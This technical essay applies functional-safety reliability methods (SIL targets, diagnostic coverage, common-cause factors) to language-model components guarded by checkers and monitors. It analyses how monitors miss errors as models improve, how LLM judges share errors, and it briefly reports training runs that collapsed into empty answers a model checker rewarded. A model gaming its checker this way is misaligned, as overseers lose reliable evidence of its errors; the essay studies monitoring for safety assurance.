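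Before checking, the same component has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1.1% on the ward and 3.2% in the clinic. Diagnostic coverage (DC), the share of these failures that the checker catches, also depends on the profile. It is 62% on the ward and 53% in the clinic.

This answers part of the objection. DC and the residual dangerous failure rate are well-defined probabilities for systematic failures once somebody specifies the profile. But they then describe the component under that profile, so a manufacturer could not print them on a data sheet as it can for a transmitter.

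The timing of failures also differs. A hardware transmitter usually breaks some time before it is needed, so diagnostics and proof tests have a chance to find the fault first. In a language model the fault is always present, and the demand triggers it. A yearly proof test therefore has no broken part to restore, and the checker can catch the error only between the model's output and the action that follows.

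Khlaaf is right that a rate does not reveal causes, but the causes of a learned system's errors often cannot be found. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, observes that when a trained network mistakes a cat for a dog, nobody can find the faulty line and correct it, so test results make sense only as statistics. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which examines the road-vehicle version of IEC 61508, similarly notes that developers of machine-learning components know from the start that these will have an error rate.

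Braband and Schäbe (2020) go furthest in this direction. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, they propose counting an AI component's errors as random failures and giving the component a share of the function's failure budget. Suppose a SIL 1 function may fail dangerously ten times per million hours and its hardware uses up four of those failures, leaving six for the AI component. If the component handles ten demands an hour, it may fail dangerously once in about 1.7 million demands. The refund component with its checker fails dangerously once in 67.

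Their proposal also requires an assessor to analyse the model itself, because they think collecting enough failure-free experience is too hard. Their worked example sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single number with a known distribution. They acknowledge that analysis becomes harder as models become more flexible, and language models are among the most flexible.

### Independence, a fixed version and correct verdicts

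To estimate the PFD from tests, an assessor draws demands from the operational profile and counts the failures. The simple calculation assumes that every test has the same probability of failure, independent of the others. According to Zhao, this requires that each demand is drawn independently from the same profile, that the component's version stays fixed, that the component resets between demands, and that the procedure for deciding whether an output failed is accurate. Each of these requirements is harder to meet with a language model.

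Responses are not independent when one affects the next, as in a conversation, or when several requests depend on the same retrieved document. Zhao warns that 2,000 such responses may hold far less information than 2,000 independent trials. In the extreme case of 100 conversations with 20 responses each, if the responses within each conversation are all right or all wrong, the 2,000 responses hold only as much information as 100 independent trials.

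The profile is harder to describe for a language model because it has to cover wording as well as subject. The model may answer two versions of the same question differently, whereas a calculator can ignore extra spaces. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which format changes that preserved the meaning shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, now an old model, by up to 76 percentage points. The experiment shows how far accuracy can vary, but not how often users write in the formats that lower it.

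The share of correct answers also depends on the mix of tasks. In another study that Zhao reports, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If four fifths of a user's tasks were like the first test and the rest were like the second, about 84% of the answers would be correct. With those proportions reversed, the figure would be about 62%.

Zhao counts a version as fixed only if the weights, system prompt, sampling settings, retrieval system, filters and routing of requests between servers all stay the same. A provider may change some of these without telling the hospital. Verdicts are also uncertain, since human reviewers disagree and models used as judges have biases.

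Zhao concludes that the concepts of software reliability still apply but that the modelling is much harder, and proposes a research programme that nobody has yet tested as a whole. The programme concerns reliability, and Zhao does not claim that a low average failure probability makes a system safe or secure. An attacker searches for inputs that cause failures instead of drawing them from the operational profile. The programme also excludes full AI agents, whose earlier actions change the conditions for later ones.

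### How little testing can show about rare failures

Even if every assumption holds, testing cannot establish very low failure rates in a practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, 1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (*Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems*, 1993) made this argument about conventional software.

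A component with failure probability p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% after about 3/p tests, so a tester whose component passes that many without a failure can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below p. The same rule works for hours of operation.

| Level | Limit per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one copy |
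|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

Braband and Schäbe give the same 300 million hours for SIL 4. One failure during the test raises the required test time by more than half, because the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7.

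Running many copies at once shortens the calendar time, and this is easier with a language model than with a valve. Obtaining realistic demands and correct verdicts is harder. The refund shop receives about 14 requests an hour, so the 300,000 hours for SIL 1 correspond to 4.2 million requests. If each verdict takes two minutes, one reviewer would need about 80 years to judge them all.

For functions needed once a year or less, the number of test demands looks manageable, since a developer could run 30,000 in a day. But the test demands have to resemble rare emergencies, and there may be few records of those.

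The shop can still measure its residual rate of 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of handling 300 requests without an undetected wrong decision is only about 1%, so an audit finds failures quickly. Testing works well for failure rates of around one percent, but it cannot support claims like those made for the best safety hardware.

### What standards and guidance now provide

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI as a software technique for correcting faults and recommends against it for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe interpret this as a rule about systems that reconfigure themselves after a fault, so it would not apply to using AI to perform the function itself.

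TR 5469 addresses that use directly. It defines usage levels as well as the three technology classes that the draft third edition adopts. Level A covers AI inside the safety system. It is split into A1, where the AI can make automated decisions, and A2, where it cannot, as with some diagnostics. Level B covers AI used only during development. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI that has no effect on the safety function because the designer has separated the two.

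No adequate methods exist for class III technology at levels A to C. If general-purpose language models belong in that class, this rules them out both in the main role and as the checker inside a safety system. At level D, developers can apply the existing standards to technology of any class.

The report accepts statistical evidence as part of a justification for class II and class III technology. Its method, which resembles that of Braband and Schäbe, is to analyse the model and then treat it as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour. It notes that this gives a confidence interval on the error rate rather than a hard upper limit, and only if the test data are similar enough to the data in use. It also suggests including rare but serious events in proportion to their risk. Zhao adds that testers who over-represent some cases must reweight the results before using them to estimate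 a failure probability.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series of technical specifications, is the successor to TR 5469 and is to contain requirements as well as guidance. DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1 on its page *Artificial intelligence* as a project for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which gives examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

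The car industry divides the problem among several documents. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers systematic faults and random hardware faults, ISO 21448 adds "functional insufficiencies" in systems with complex sensors, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI systems in conjunction with both. A functional insufficiency is a limit on what a system can do even when nothing has broken. A fluent wrong answer is closer to a functional insufficiency than to a hardware fault. For automated driving, ISO/TS 5083 treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety evidence, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025).

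These documents show little sign of an agreed coverage figure for AI components. Under TR 5469's guidance on monitors, developers should consider which faults a monitor detects, how those faults show up, how well different monitors perform and what happens after an alarm. The guidance gives no percentages like the 60%, 90% and 99% in IEC 61508's tables for hardware diagnostics. The contents list of a late draft of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), includes quantitative targets, metrics and thresholds but has no heading for diagnostic coverage.

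### Giving the safety requirement to a monitor

A designer can avoid rating the model by giving the whole safety requirement to a separate monitor. In the version Morikawa and Matsubara describe, the monitor checks the learned component's output or its effect on the equipment. When it detects danger, it stops the component or substitutes a safe value. The designer must show that the monitor and the component are sufficiently independent, which means finding and removing shared causes of failure and ways one's failure could cause the other's. The learned component then counts as unrelated to safety, and the monitor must meet the SIL that the component would have needed.

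*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) makes the same case for cars under ISO 26262, arguing that the AI component may fail silently as long as the monitor provides the diagnostic coverage and triggers the safe state.

Suppose a language model chooses the heating programme for an industrial oven, and a separate cut-off turns off the power at 250 °C. If overheating is the only hazard, engineers can rate the cut-off without knowing how often the model chooses badly. The cut-off consists of ordinary parts, so they can calculate its DC and SFF in the usual way. It has to act early enough, because the oven may keep getting hotter after the power goes off.

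The model still affects safety indirectly, because each dangerous setting it chooses is a demand on the cut-off. The cut-off would be a rarely used safety function if this happened every few years, but the stricter limits for frequent use would apply if it happened every day. TR 5469 gives a similar example for level C, an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act.

This design works for the oven because one measurement is enough to detect the danger, but the hospital has no such measurement. A simple rule can reject a warfarin dose of 50 mg, but not the wrong dose of 5 mg. A slightly better rule, requiring the recorded dose to appear in the letter, would catch some errors but not this one, because the letter contains both the old dose of 5 mg and the new dose of 3 mg.

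The hospital could tighten the rule until it was safe, for example by sending every letter about warfarin to a pharmacist, but then the component would save no work on those letters. TR 5469 describes the same problem in control systems, where overly simple limits can make a learned controller behave just like the limiter and cancel the benefit of using it.

A technical supervisor is also sometimes not feasible, according to the report, for instance when the decisions are highly complex. A human supervisor may not reduce the risk enough and can add to it. In the report's example, a driver does not notice black ice, does not understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

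A monitor can detect the wrong warfarin dose only if it can interpret the letter. TR 5469 allows a monitor to use AI if the developer can justify how independent it is of the main system. A second language model could compare the record with the letter, but its errors would also be systematic, and the hospital would have to measure its coverage on letters like those it receives.

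## Probability models of a component and its checker

If a component is wrong on 5% of demands and its checker catches 70% of errors, 1.5% of demands should end in an undetected error. The 1.5% is correct only if the 70% applies to this component's errors on the demands it actually receives. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) presents a probability model that explains why. The paper is about conventional software, where engineers readily trust checkers because a checker is usually simpler than the program it checks. Popov and Strigini concluded that predicting the reliability of a program with a checker is as hard as predicting that of two programs doing the same job.

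### The model

The model uses three quantities for each possible demand x:

- P(x): the probability of x in the operational profile, as before
- θ(x) (theta): the probability that the component fails on x
- C(x): the probability that the checker catches the failure, given that the component has failed on x

In conventional software, θ(x) represents uncertainty about which faults the developers left in the program. For a language model that samples its outputs, θ(x) can also be the chance of a wrong output, called F(x) earlier.

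A demand x ends in an undetected failure if the component fails and the checker misses it, which has probability θ(x) × (1 − C(x)). Let E[ ] stand for the average over all demands, weighted by P(x). Then

P(undetected failure) = E[θ × (1 − C)] = E[θ] − E[θ × C]

The average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages. The difference is the covariance:

Cov(θ, C) = E[θ × C] − E[θ] × E[C]

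Substituting this into the previous line gives

P(undetected failure) = E[θ] × (1 − E[C]) − Cov(θ, C)

The first term is the naive estimate, the component's failure rate times the checker's average miss rate, and the covariance corrects it. The naive estimate is too low if the checker does worst on the demands where the component fails most, because the covariance is then negative and subtracting it raises the total. It is too high if the checker does best on those demands, and exact if θ or C is the same for every demand. Popov and Strigini point out that nobody knows the sign of the covariance in advance, so the naive estimate is not a safe upper or lower limit.

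Diagnostic coverage (DC) needs the same correction:

DC = E[θ × C] / E[θ] = E[C] + Cov(θ, C) / E[θ]

### Easy and hard demands

Suppose 90% of demands are easy. The component fails on 1% of them, and the checker catches 95% of those failures. The other 10% are hard. The component fails on 40% of them, and the checker catches 40% of those failures. The table shows the result for 100,000 demands.

| Demands | Number | Failures | Caught | Missed |
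|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90,000 | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| All | 100,000 | 4,900 | 2,455 | 2,445 |

The checker's coverage, averaged over demands, is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%. If failures and coverage were independent, a failure rate of 4.9% would leave undetected failures on 4.9% × 10.5%, or about 0.51%, of demands. The true figure is 2.4%, nearly five times as high. The whole difference comes from the covariance between failure probability and coverage, which is −0.0193.

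True coverage is 2,455 / 4,900, or 50%. The 89.5% figure is too high because it weights the two groups by their share of demands, whereas coverage should weight them by their share of failures. Hard demands make up 10% of the demands but 82% of the failures.

This mistake is easy to make. Popov and Strigini describe testers who divide the demands into groups, measure coverage in each group, and weight the results by how often each group occurs. A tester who planted one error in every letter of a representative sample would also get a figure near 89.5%, because the easy letters would contain 90% of the planted errors.

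### Coverage of a particular component

The 50% coverage depends on the checker, the component and the mix of demands. A different mix would change it, as in the hospital's two departments, and so would a different component, even with the same checker and demands. The next table compares the original component with three changed versions, assuming that the checker still catches 95% of failures on easy demands and 40% on hard ones.

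| Component | Failures, easy | Failures, hard | Caught | Missed | DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 4,000 | 2,455 | 2,445 | 50% |
| No easy errors | 0 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 40% |
| Half as many hard errors | 900 | 2,000 | 1,655 | 1,245 | 57% |
| No easy errors, 5% more hard errors | 0 | 4,200 | 1,680 | 2,520 | 40% |

Removing the easy errors lowers coverage from 50% to 40%, even though slightly fewer errors get through. An engineer who saw only the coverage figure might think the checker had gotten worse. The last version is more troubling because it makes 14% fewer errors than the original, yet 3% more errors get through. Its new errors are of a kind that the checker often misses.

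Popov and Strigini also warn that a bug fix can remove a fault whose failures the checker caught and introduce another whose failures it misses. A change is certain to help only if it corrects the component's response to some demands without causing failures on any it used to handle correctly, and new versions of language models rarely come with that guarantee.

Coverage can differ between two components that fail on exactly the same demands, because a checker responds to the particular wrong output. For example, the hospital's dose limit would catch the error if a component misread the warfarin dose as 50 mg, but not if it misread the dose as 5 mg. C(x) is therefore an average over the wrong outputs a given component tends to produce for x.

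A checker that catches every possible error is an exception, since its coverage is 100% for any component. Such checkers exist for some calculations, such as reversible functions, where the checker can apply the inverse to the output and compare the result with the original input. The hospital cannot use this check because it cannot reconstruct a discharge letter from a medication record.

### The simulated-driving experiment

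In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether a learned component can become better on its own but less safe with its monitor. Their controller was a neural network that drove a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and they saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. A separate monitor, which used no machine learning and stayed the same throughout, measured distances with a simulated laser scanner and braked hard if a collision was close.

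Each controller drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips, four traffic conditions and four random seeds. It first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the run and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Coverage was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented. In this set-up, the monitor could not cause a crash by, for instance, braking in front of another car.

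The clearest comparison is between C2 and C5, the two best controllers.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 | C5 | Coverage, C2 | C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
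| Twice as many of both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

Without the monitor, C5 crashed 26% to 42% less often than C2, but with the monitor it crashed 4% to 18% more often than C2 in all four conditions. The extra training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. Assuming that the coverage measured with C2 still held for C5 would have given a predicted average of 0.107 crashes per km over the four conditions, 39% below the actual average of 0.174.

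Without the monitor, the car crashed about every one to three kilometres, far more often than any real car. The controllers also came from a single training run, so chance may explain the smallest differences, such as the 4% in default traffic. With the monitor, C5 was still safer than C1 in every condition. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. They conclude that developers need to assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller.

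### Replacing the model behind an unchanged checker

Likewise, when a company upgrades its language model but keeps the old checker, whether the upgrade helps depends on how far coverage falls. Suppose a new model cut the refund shop's wrong decisions from 5% to 3%. More errors would still get through than before if coverage fell below 50%.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, come close to a direct test with language models. Fourteen open models and GPT-4o solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and each then checked solutions from all 15 models without seeing the correct answers. The better a model was at solving the problems, the harder its errors were to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

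Harder problems cannot easily explain this gap, because the comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once. In their wrong solutions, weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, while stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. In the probability model, C(x) was lower for the stronger models on the same demands.

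On these figures, the checker misses 32% of the weak model's errors and 83% of the strong model's. The strong model would have to make less than 39% as many errors as the weak one for fewer of them to get through, which it might well do. In another of the tests, on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, the larger of two Gemma models led by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o filtered out the solutions it judged wrong, the lead shrank to 2.5 points. The checker removed most of the benefit of the better model but, unlike the driving monitor, did not reverse the order.

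Zhou and colleagues also found that the share of errors caught showed no clear trend with problem difficulty. Harder problems mainly led the checkers to reject more correct solutions, often because a checker compared them with a wrong answer it had worked out itself. The pattern in the easy-and-hard example is therefore only one possibility, and a model used as a checker may raise false alarms on hard demands instead of missing errors. The models in these tests are now old, though the main results also held for reasoning models and for the larger Qwen3-235B.

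Coverage can fall further if developers train the component against the checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker decides which answers earn a reward. In one study that used a language model as the checker, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the checker accepted. Weak software tests in another study also accepted some wrong programs, but the share of such programs did not grow over 800 training steps.

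Gupta and Joshi conclude that a checker's error rates shift as the model improves, though they regard this as a hypothesis for checkers that have a reference answer. They recommend measuring the rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. The same measurements make sense before and after a company changes its model, prompt or tools.

### A second language model as checker

Many systems use a second language model to check the first. The simplest arrangement is for the second model to answer the same question and raise an alarm if the answers differ. An error then gets through only if both models give the same wrong answer, so

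DC = 1 − P(checker also wrong, given that the component is wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong)

A checker misses a component's error when it picks the same wrong option. With one correct and three wrong options per question, a checker that is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the component, and picks among the wrong options at random misses 10% × 1/3 of the component's errors, so DC is 97%. If the checker is instead wrong on half of the questions that the component gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the errors, and DC is 70%.

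*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Using one model's answers to mark the others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than it, because the errors they shared with it were marked correct.

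*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even higher agreement on a benchmark of legal questions, where models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although 98% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the overlap between models' errors, since every model can choose the same plausible wrong option. A program can be wrong in many more ways. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) recorded which tests were failed by programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. Programs by different models still failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Running five programs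 and taking the majority output raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected from independent failures. When one model wrote all the programs, the gain was less than 30% of the expected gain.

Human programmers have the same problem. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs written by separate people often failed on the same inputs. Nogueira and colleagues took their approach from that experiment.

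### Shared errors and the common-cause factor β

Hardware engineers describe shared failures with the common-cause factor β (beta), the fraction of a channel's failures that also disable the other channels. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* guide gives a formula for two channels of which one is enough. For dangerous undetected failures and a proof test every T hours, the probability of failure on demand is

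((1 − β) × λDU × T)² / 3 + β × λDU × T / 2

The second channel reduces only the first term. For two of the pressure transmitters described earlier, tested once a year and with a β of 10%, the first term is 0.000005 and the second is 0.00022. Common causes therefore account for 98% of the total. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical β values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment.

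Studies of language models usually report the correlation between two models' errors, written ρ (rho), which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If both models have the same error rate p, then

P(second model wrong, given that the first is wrong) = p + ρ × (1 − p)

When errors are rare, this is close to ρ, so ρ is a rough counterpart of β. But β refers only to failures with a shared cause, while ρ measures any overlap beyond chance.

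Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 matched the labels 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula, when one of the three is wrong, each of the others is wrong about 60% of the time. That is at least six times the usual values of β in hardware. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which would count against every model.

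These results also allow a rough estimate of coverage. Suppose a leading model picks one of two options, a second model also picks one as a check, and a disagreement raises an alarm. The check misses an error exactly when the second model is wrong too. The table assumes a leading model that is wrong 11% of the time and uses the average accuracies and correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured. The last row shows a hypothetical checker whose errors are independent of the leading model's.

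| Second model | Accuracy | Error correlation | DC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model from another company | 89% | 0.42 | 52% | 6% |
| Small open model | 66% | 0.07 | 57% | 33% |
| Leading model with independent errors | 89% | 0 | 89% | 11% |

Correlated errors cut the coverage of a strong checker from 89% to 52%. A small open model shares few errors with the leading model and catches slightly more of that model's errors than the strong checker does, but it also flags a third of the correct choices. Low correlation alone is not enough to make a good checker. A large improvement factor can also be misleading. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), pairing a human-written program with one by a small local model gave an improvement factor of 2.9 million, but almost all of the pair's reliability came from the human's program.

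Adding checkers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. By the usual estimate, n models with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so they were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation no number of models could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The items included many on which human annotators disagreed, but by Kohli's estimate, shared difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

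Such a panel is not always better than its best member. Kohli's was barely better on one set of questions and worse on two others. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each combination alone. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so using a different model helped more than using a different prompt.

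*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher figure for forecasts, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from events that no forecaster could have foreseen, so it is a poor guide to how often one model would catch another's mistakes.

An average correlation also hides groups of models that fail together. Hossain and colleagues examined 319 cases in which the majority of a panel of small open models was wrong. In 104 of them, removing one group of models with similar errors made the majority correct.

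Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) apply a common-cause factor to language models in *More Agents, More Reliable?*. Their system uses three models to read the official hazard statements for a chemical from a web page and takes a majority vote. They had no measured value for the factor, so they tried values from 0 to 1. Increasing the factor from 0 to 1 raised the upper estimate of the system's failure probability only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because they applied it to the failures of the best model, which had made no errors in the tests.

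The two weaker models failed in 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 runs on the harder chemicals. If their failures were independent, both would be expected to fail in about three runs, but there were no such runs. However, the runs covered only seven of these chemicals, and one model's failures all came from a single chemical and the other's from three. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate a 4/7 probability of no overlap by chance alone, so the result is weak evidence of how often the two models share errors.

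## The ground truth and sample sizes that a coverage estimate needs

Calculating the refund checker's diagnostic coverage (DC) of 70% requires an auditor who has reviewed all 10,000 requests and knows which decisions were wrong. A real shop has no such auditor. The denominator of DC is the number of dangerous failures, including those nobody noticed. The shop can count the 350 wrong decisions that its checker flagged, because employees review every flagged decision. The other 150 look the same as correct decisions in its records.

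Suppose customers complain about 30 of those 150. The shop now knows of 380 wrong decisions, of which the checker caught 350, and calculates a DC of 92%. If nobody had complained, it would have calculated 100%. The fewer missed errors the shop learns of, the better the checker appears. User feedback is also selective, as Zhao points out. Customers will probably write in when the shop wrongly refuses them but not when they receive too much.

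Further analysis of the same records cannot solve this. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) constructs cases with identical audit records but different true outcomes, so no calculation on the records can tell them apart. The shop needs new evidence about the decisions that passed.

### Where reference labels come from

That evidence consists of reference labels, the verdicts that an evaluator treats as true when scoring a checker. The labels come from six main sources.

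| Source | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Known injected fault | Kinds of error that nobody thought to inject | Low, since whoever planted the fault knows the answer |
| Executable test | Errors that the test does not exercise | Writing the test, then almost nothing per run |
| Database state | Errors that leave the right final state, such as a false statement to a customer | Working out the correct final state for each task |
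| Expert review | Errors that the expert overlooks | Minutes to hours per output |
| Later outcome | Harm that nobody reports or traces to its cause | Little money, but weeks or months of delay |
| Another model | Errors it shares with the component or the checker | Very little per output |

Tests and other fixed rules raise few false alarms but cover only the comparisons they were written to make. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a rule that traced reported numbers to their source flagged every inconsistency between a report, its results file and its log, but could not detect a result that was wrong in all three. A language model flagged 23 of 25 fabricated results of this kind, but where both methods ran, all the false alarms came from the model.

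Labels in published benchmarks can also be wrong. *VeriCUA* (2026) examined 814 recorded runs of AI agents that operate phones, computers and websites. Its verifier disagreed with the benchmark's label on 81 of them, and a model from another family then judged those 81 afresh. Rechecking only the disputed labels takes little work, but it misses any mistake that the verifier and the benchmark share. Correcting labels this way can raise the verifier's measured accuracy but cannot lower it.

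Expert review is slow, but it is usually the standard for judging the other sources. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed about 200 person-hours to label about 5,000 items of feedback from five models on 366 faulty student programs, or a little over two minutes per item.

They also tested 14 models as replacements for the experts. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the items were invalid, so a model with those rates would be right about 91% of the time despite missing most of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 84% of the valid feedback. Rejecting every item that at least four of the 14 models marked invalid raised the share of invalid feedback rejected to only 31%. These models are now old, but a team that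 wants to use a newer one as its ground truth would have to measure the same two rates.

### A random audit of the passed outputs

The shop can estimate the number of missed errors by having people review a random sample of the decisions that the checker passed. The component made 9,700 decisions and the checker flagged 810, which leaves 8,890. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, developed this design for programs that search electronic health records (EHR) for patients with a particular condition. Reviewers read every record that the program flags and a random sample of the rest. The estimate is then

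missed errors = errors found in the audit × (passed outputs / audited outputs)

If an audit of 1,000 passed decisions finds 17 errors, the shop estimates 151 missed errors in total (17 × 8.89). DC is then 350 / (350 + 151), or 70%. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact binomial confidence interval, for the share of errors among passed decisions is 1.0% to 2.7%. This corresponds to 88 to 241 missed errors and a DC of about 59% to 80%.

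In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) use the same interval to certify how often a language model behaves acceptably. The interval requires independent draws from a stated distribution, and *Lumos* is a programming language for generating test prompts that meet this condition. The shop can meet it closely enough by having a computer randomly pick which decisions to audit.

The multiplication by 8.89 is essential because a shop that pooled everything its employees had reviewed would count 350 caught errors and 17 missed ones, and report a DC of 95%. Tang and colleagues call the resulting overestimate partial verification bias. In their simulations, pooling overstated the share of cases caught by 13 percentage points on average.

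Even a well-designed audit can be imprecise. Tang and colleagues tested theirs on 2,503 breast cancer patients whose records they had already reviewed in full, so they knew that a program for detecting recurrence within three years caught 63% of cases. They repeatedly drew samples of 125 records the program had not flagged and estimated that percentage from each sample. The middle 95% of the estimates ran from 45% to 87%. The program had missed only 40 cases, so a sample contained about two of them on average, and one more or one fewer changed the estimate a lot.

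The shop should also fix the size of the audit in advance, or use a method that allows for repeated checks. A manager who watches the figure and stops the audit when it looks good will often be misled. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 evaluations, recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 agent tasks. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 54% of the evaluations. A wider interval designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5%.

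### Mistakes by the reviewer

Nearly all passed decisions are correct, so a reviewer who occasionally rejects a correct one can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the reviewer recognises every wrong decision but also rejects 1% of the correct ones. Scaled up to the 8,740 correct decisions that passed, this adds about 87 correct decisions to the count of missed errors. The same rate among the 460 correct decisions that the checker flagged adds only about five to the count of caught errors, so the estimated DC falls from 70% to about 60%.

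Overlooked errors matter less if the reviewer overlooks the same share of errors in flagged and passed decisions. If that share is 10%, the estimated DC is 315 / 450, still 70%, although the estimated residual dangerous failure rate is too low. But the errors that passed are probably less obvious, and a flag encourages the reviewer to look harder. If the reviewer overlooks half of the errors that passed and none of those flagged, the estimated DC rises to 82%.

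A second reviewer can correct the first reviewer's false rejections by checking every rejected decision, which at the 1% rate above is only about 27 of the 1,000 audited decisions. Finding errors that the first reviewer overlooked takes more work, because the second reviewer has to read decisions that the first accepted.

Hiding the checker's verdict from reviewers also helps. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), human reviewers checked language-model judges that look for agents doing more than the user asked. The reviewers saw the conversation and the scoring rules but not the judge's verdict or the agent's name.

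### How many failures a coverage claim needs

DC is a proportion of failures, so the precision of an estimate depends on how many failures the sample contains. If a diagnostic catches n independent failures in a row and cⁿ is below 5%, we can say with 95% confidence that its coverage is above c, by the same reasoning as for failure-free tests. The table applies this to the three coverage levels that IEC 61508 uses for hardware diagnostics. The last two columns give the average number of randomly chosen outputs that reviewers must label to find n failures.

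| Coverage to show | Failures needed, none missed | Failures needed, one missed | Labelled outputs if 5% fail | Labelled outputs if 0.1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 120 | 6,000 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 580 | 29,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 5,980 | 299,000 |

Labelling 299,000 outputs at two minutes each would take one person about five working years. The sample sizes are also minimums, because they assume the checker misses no failures. A checker whose true coverage is 95% has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 failures in a test for 90% coverage.

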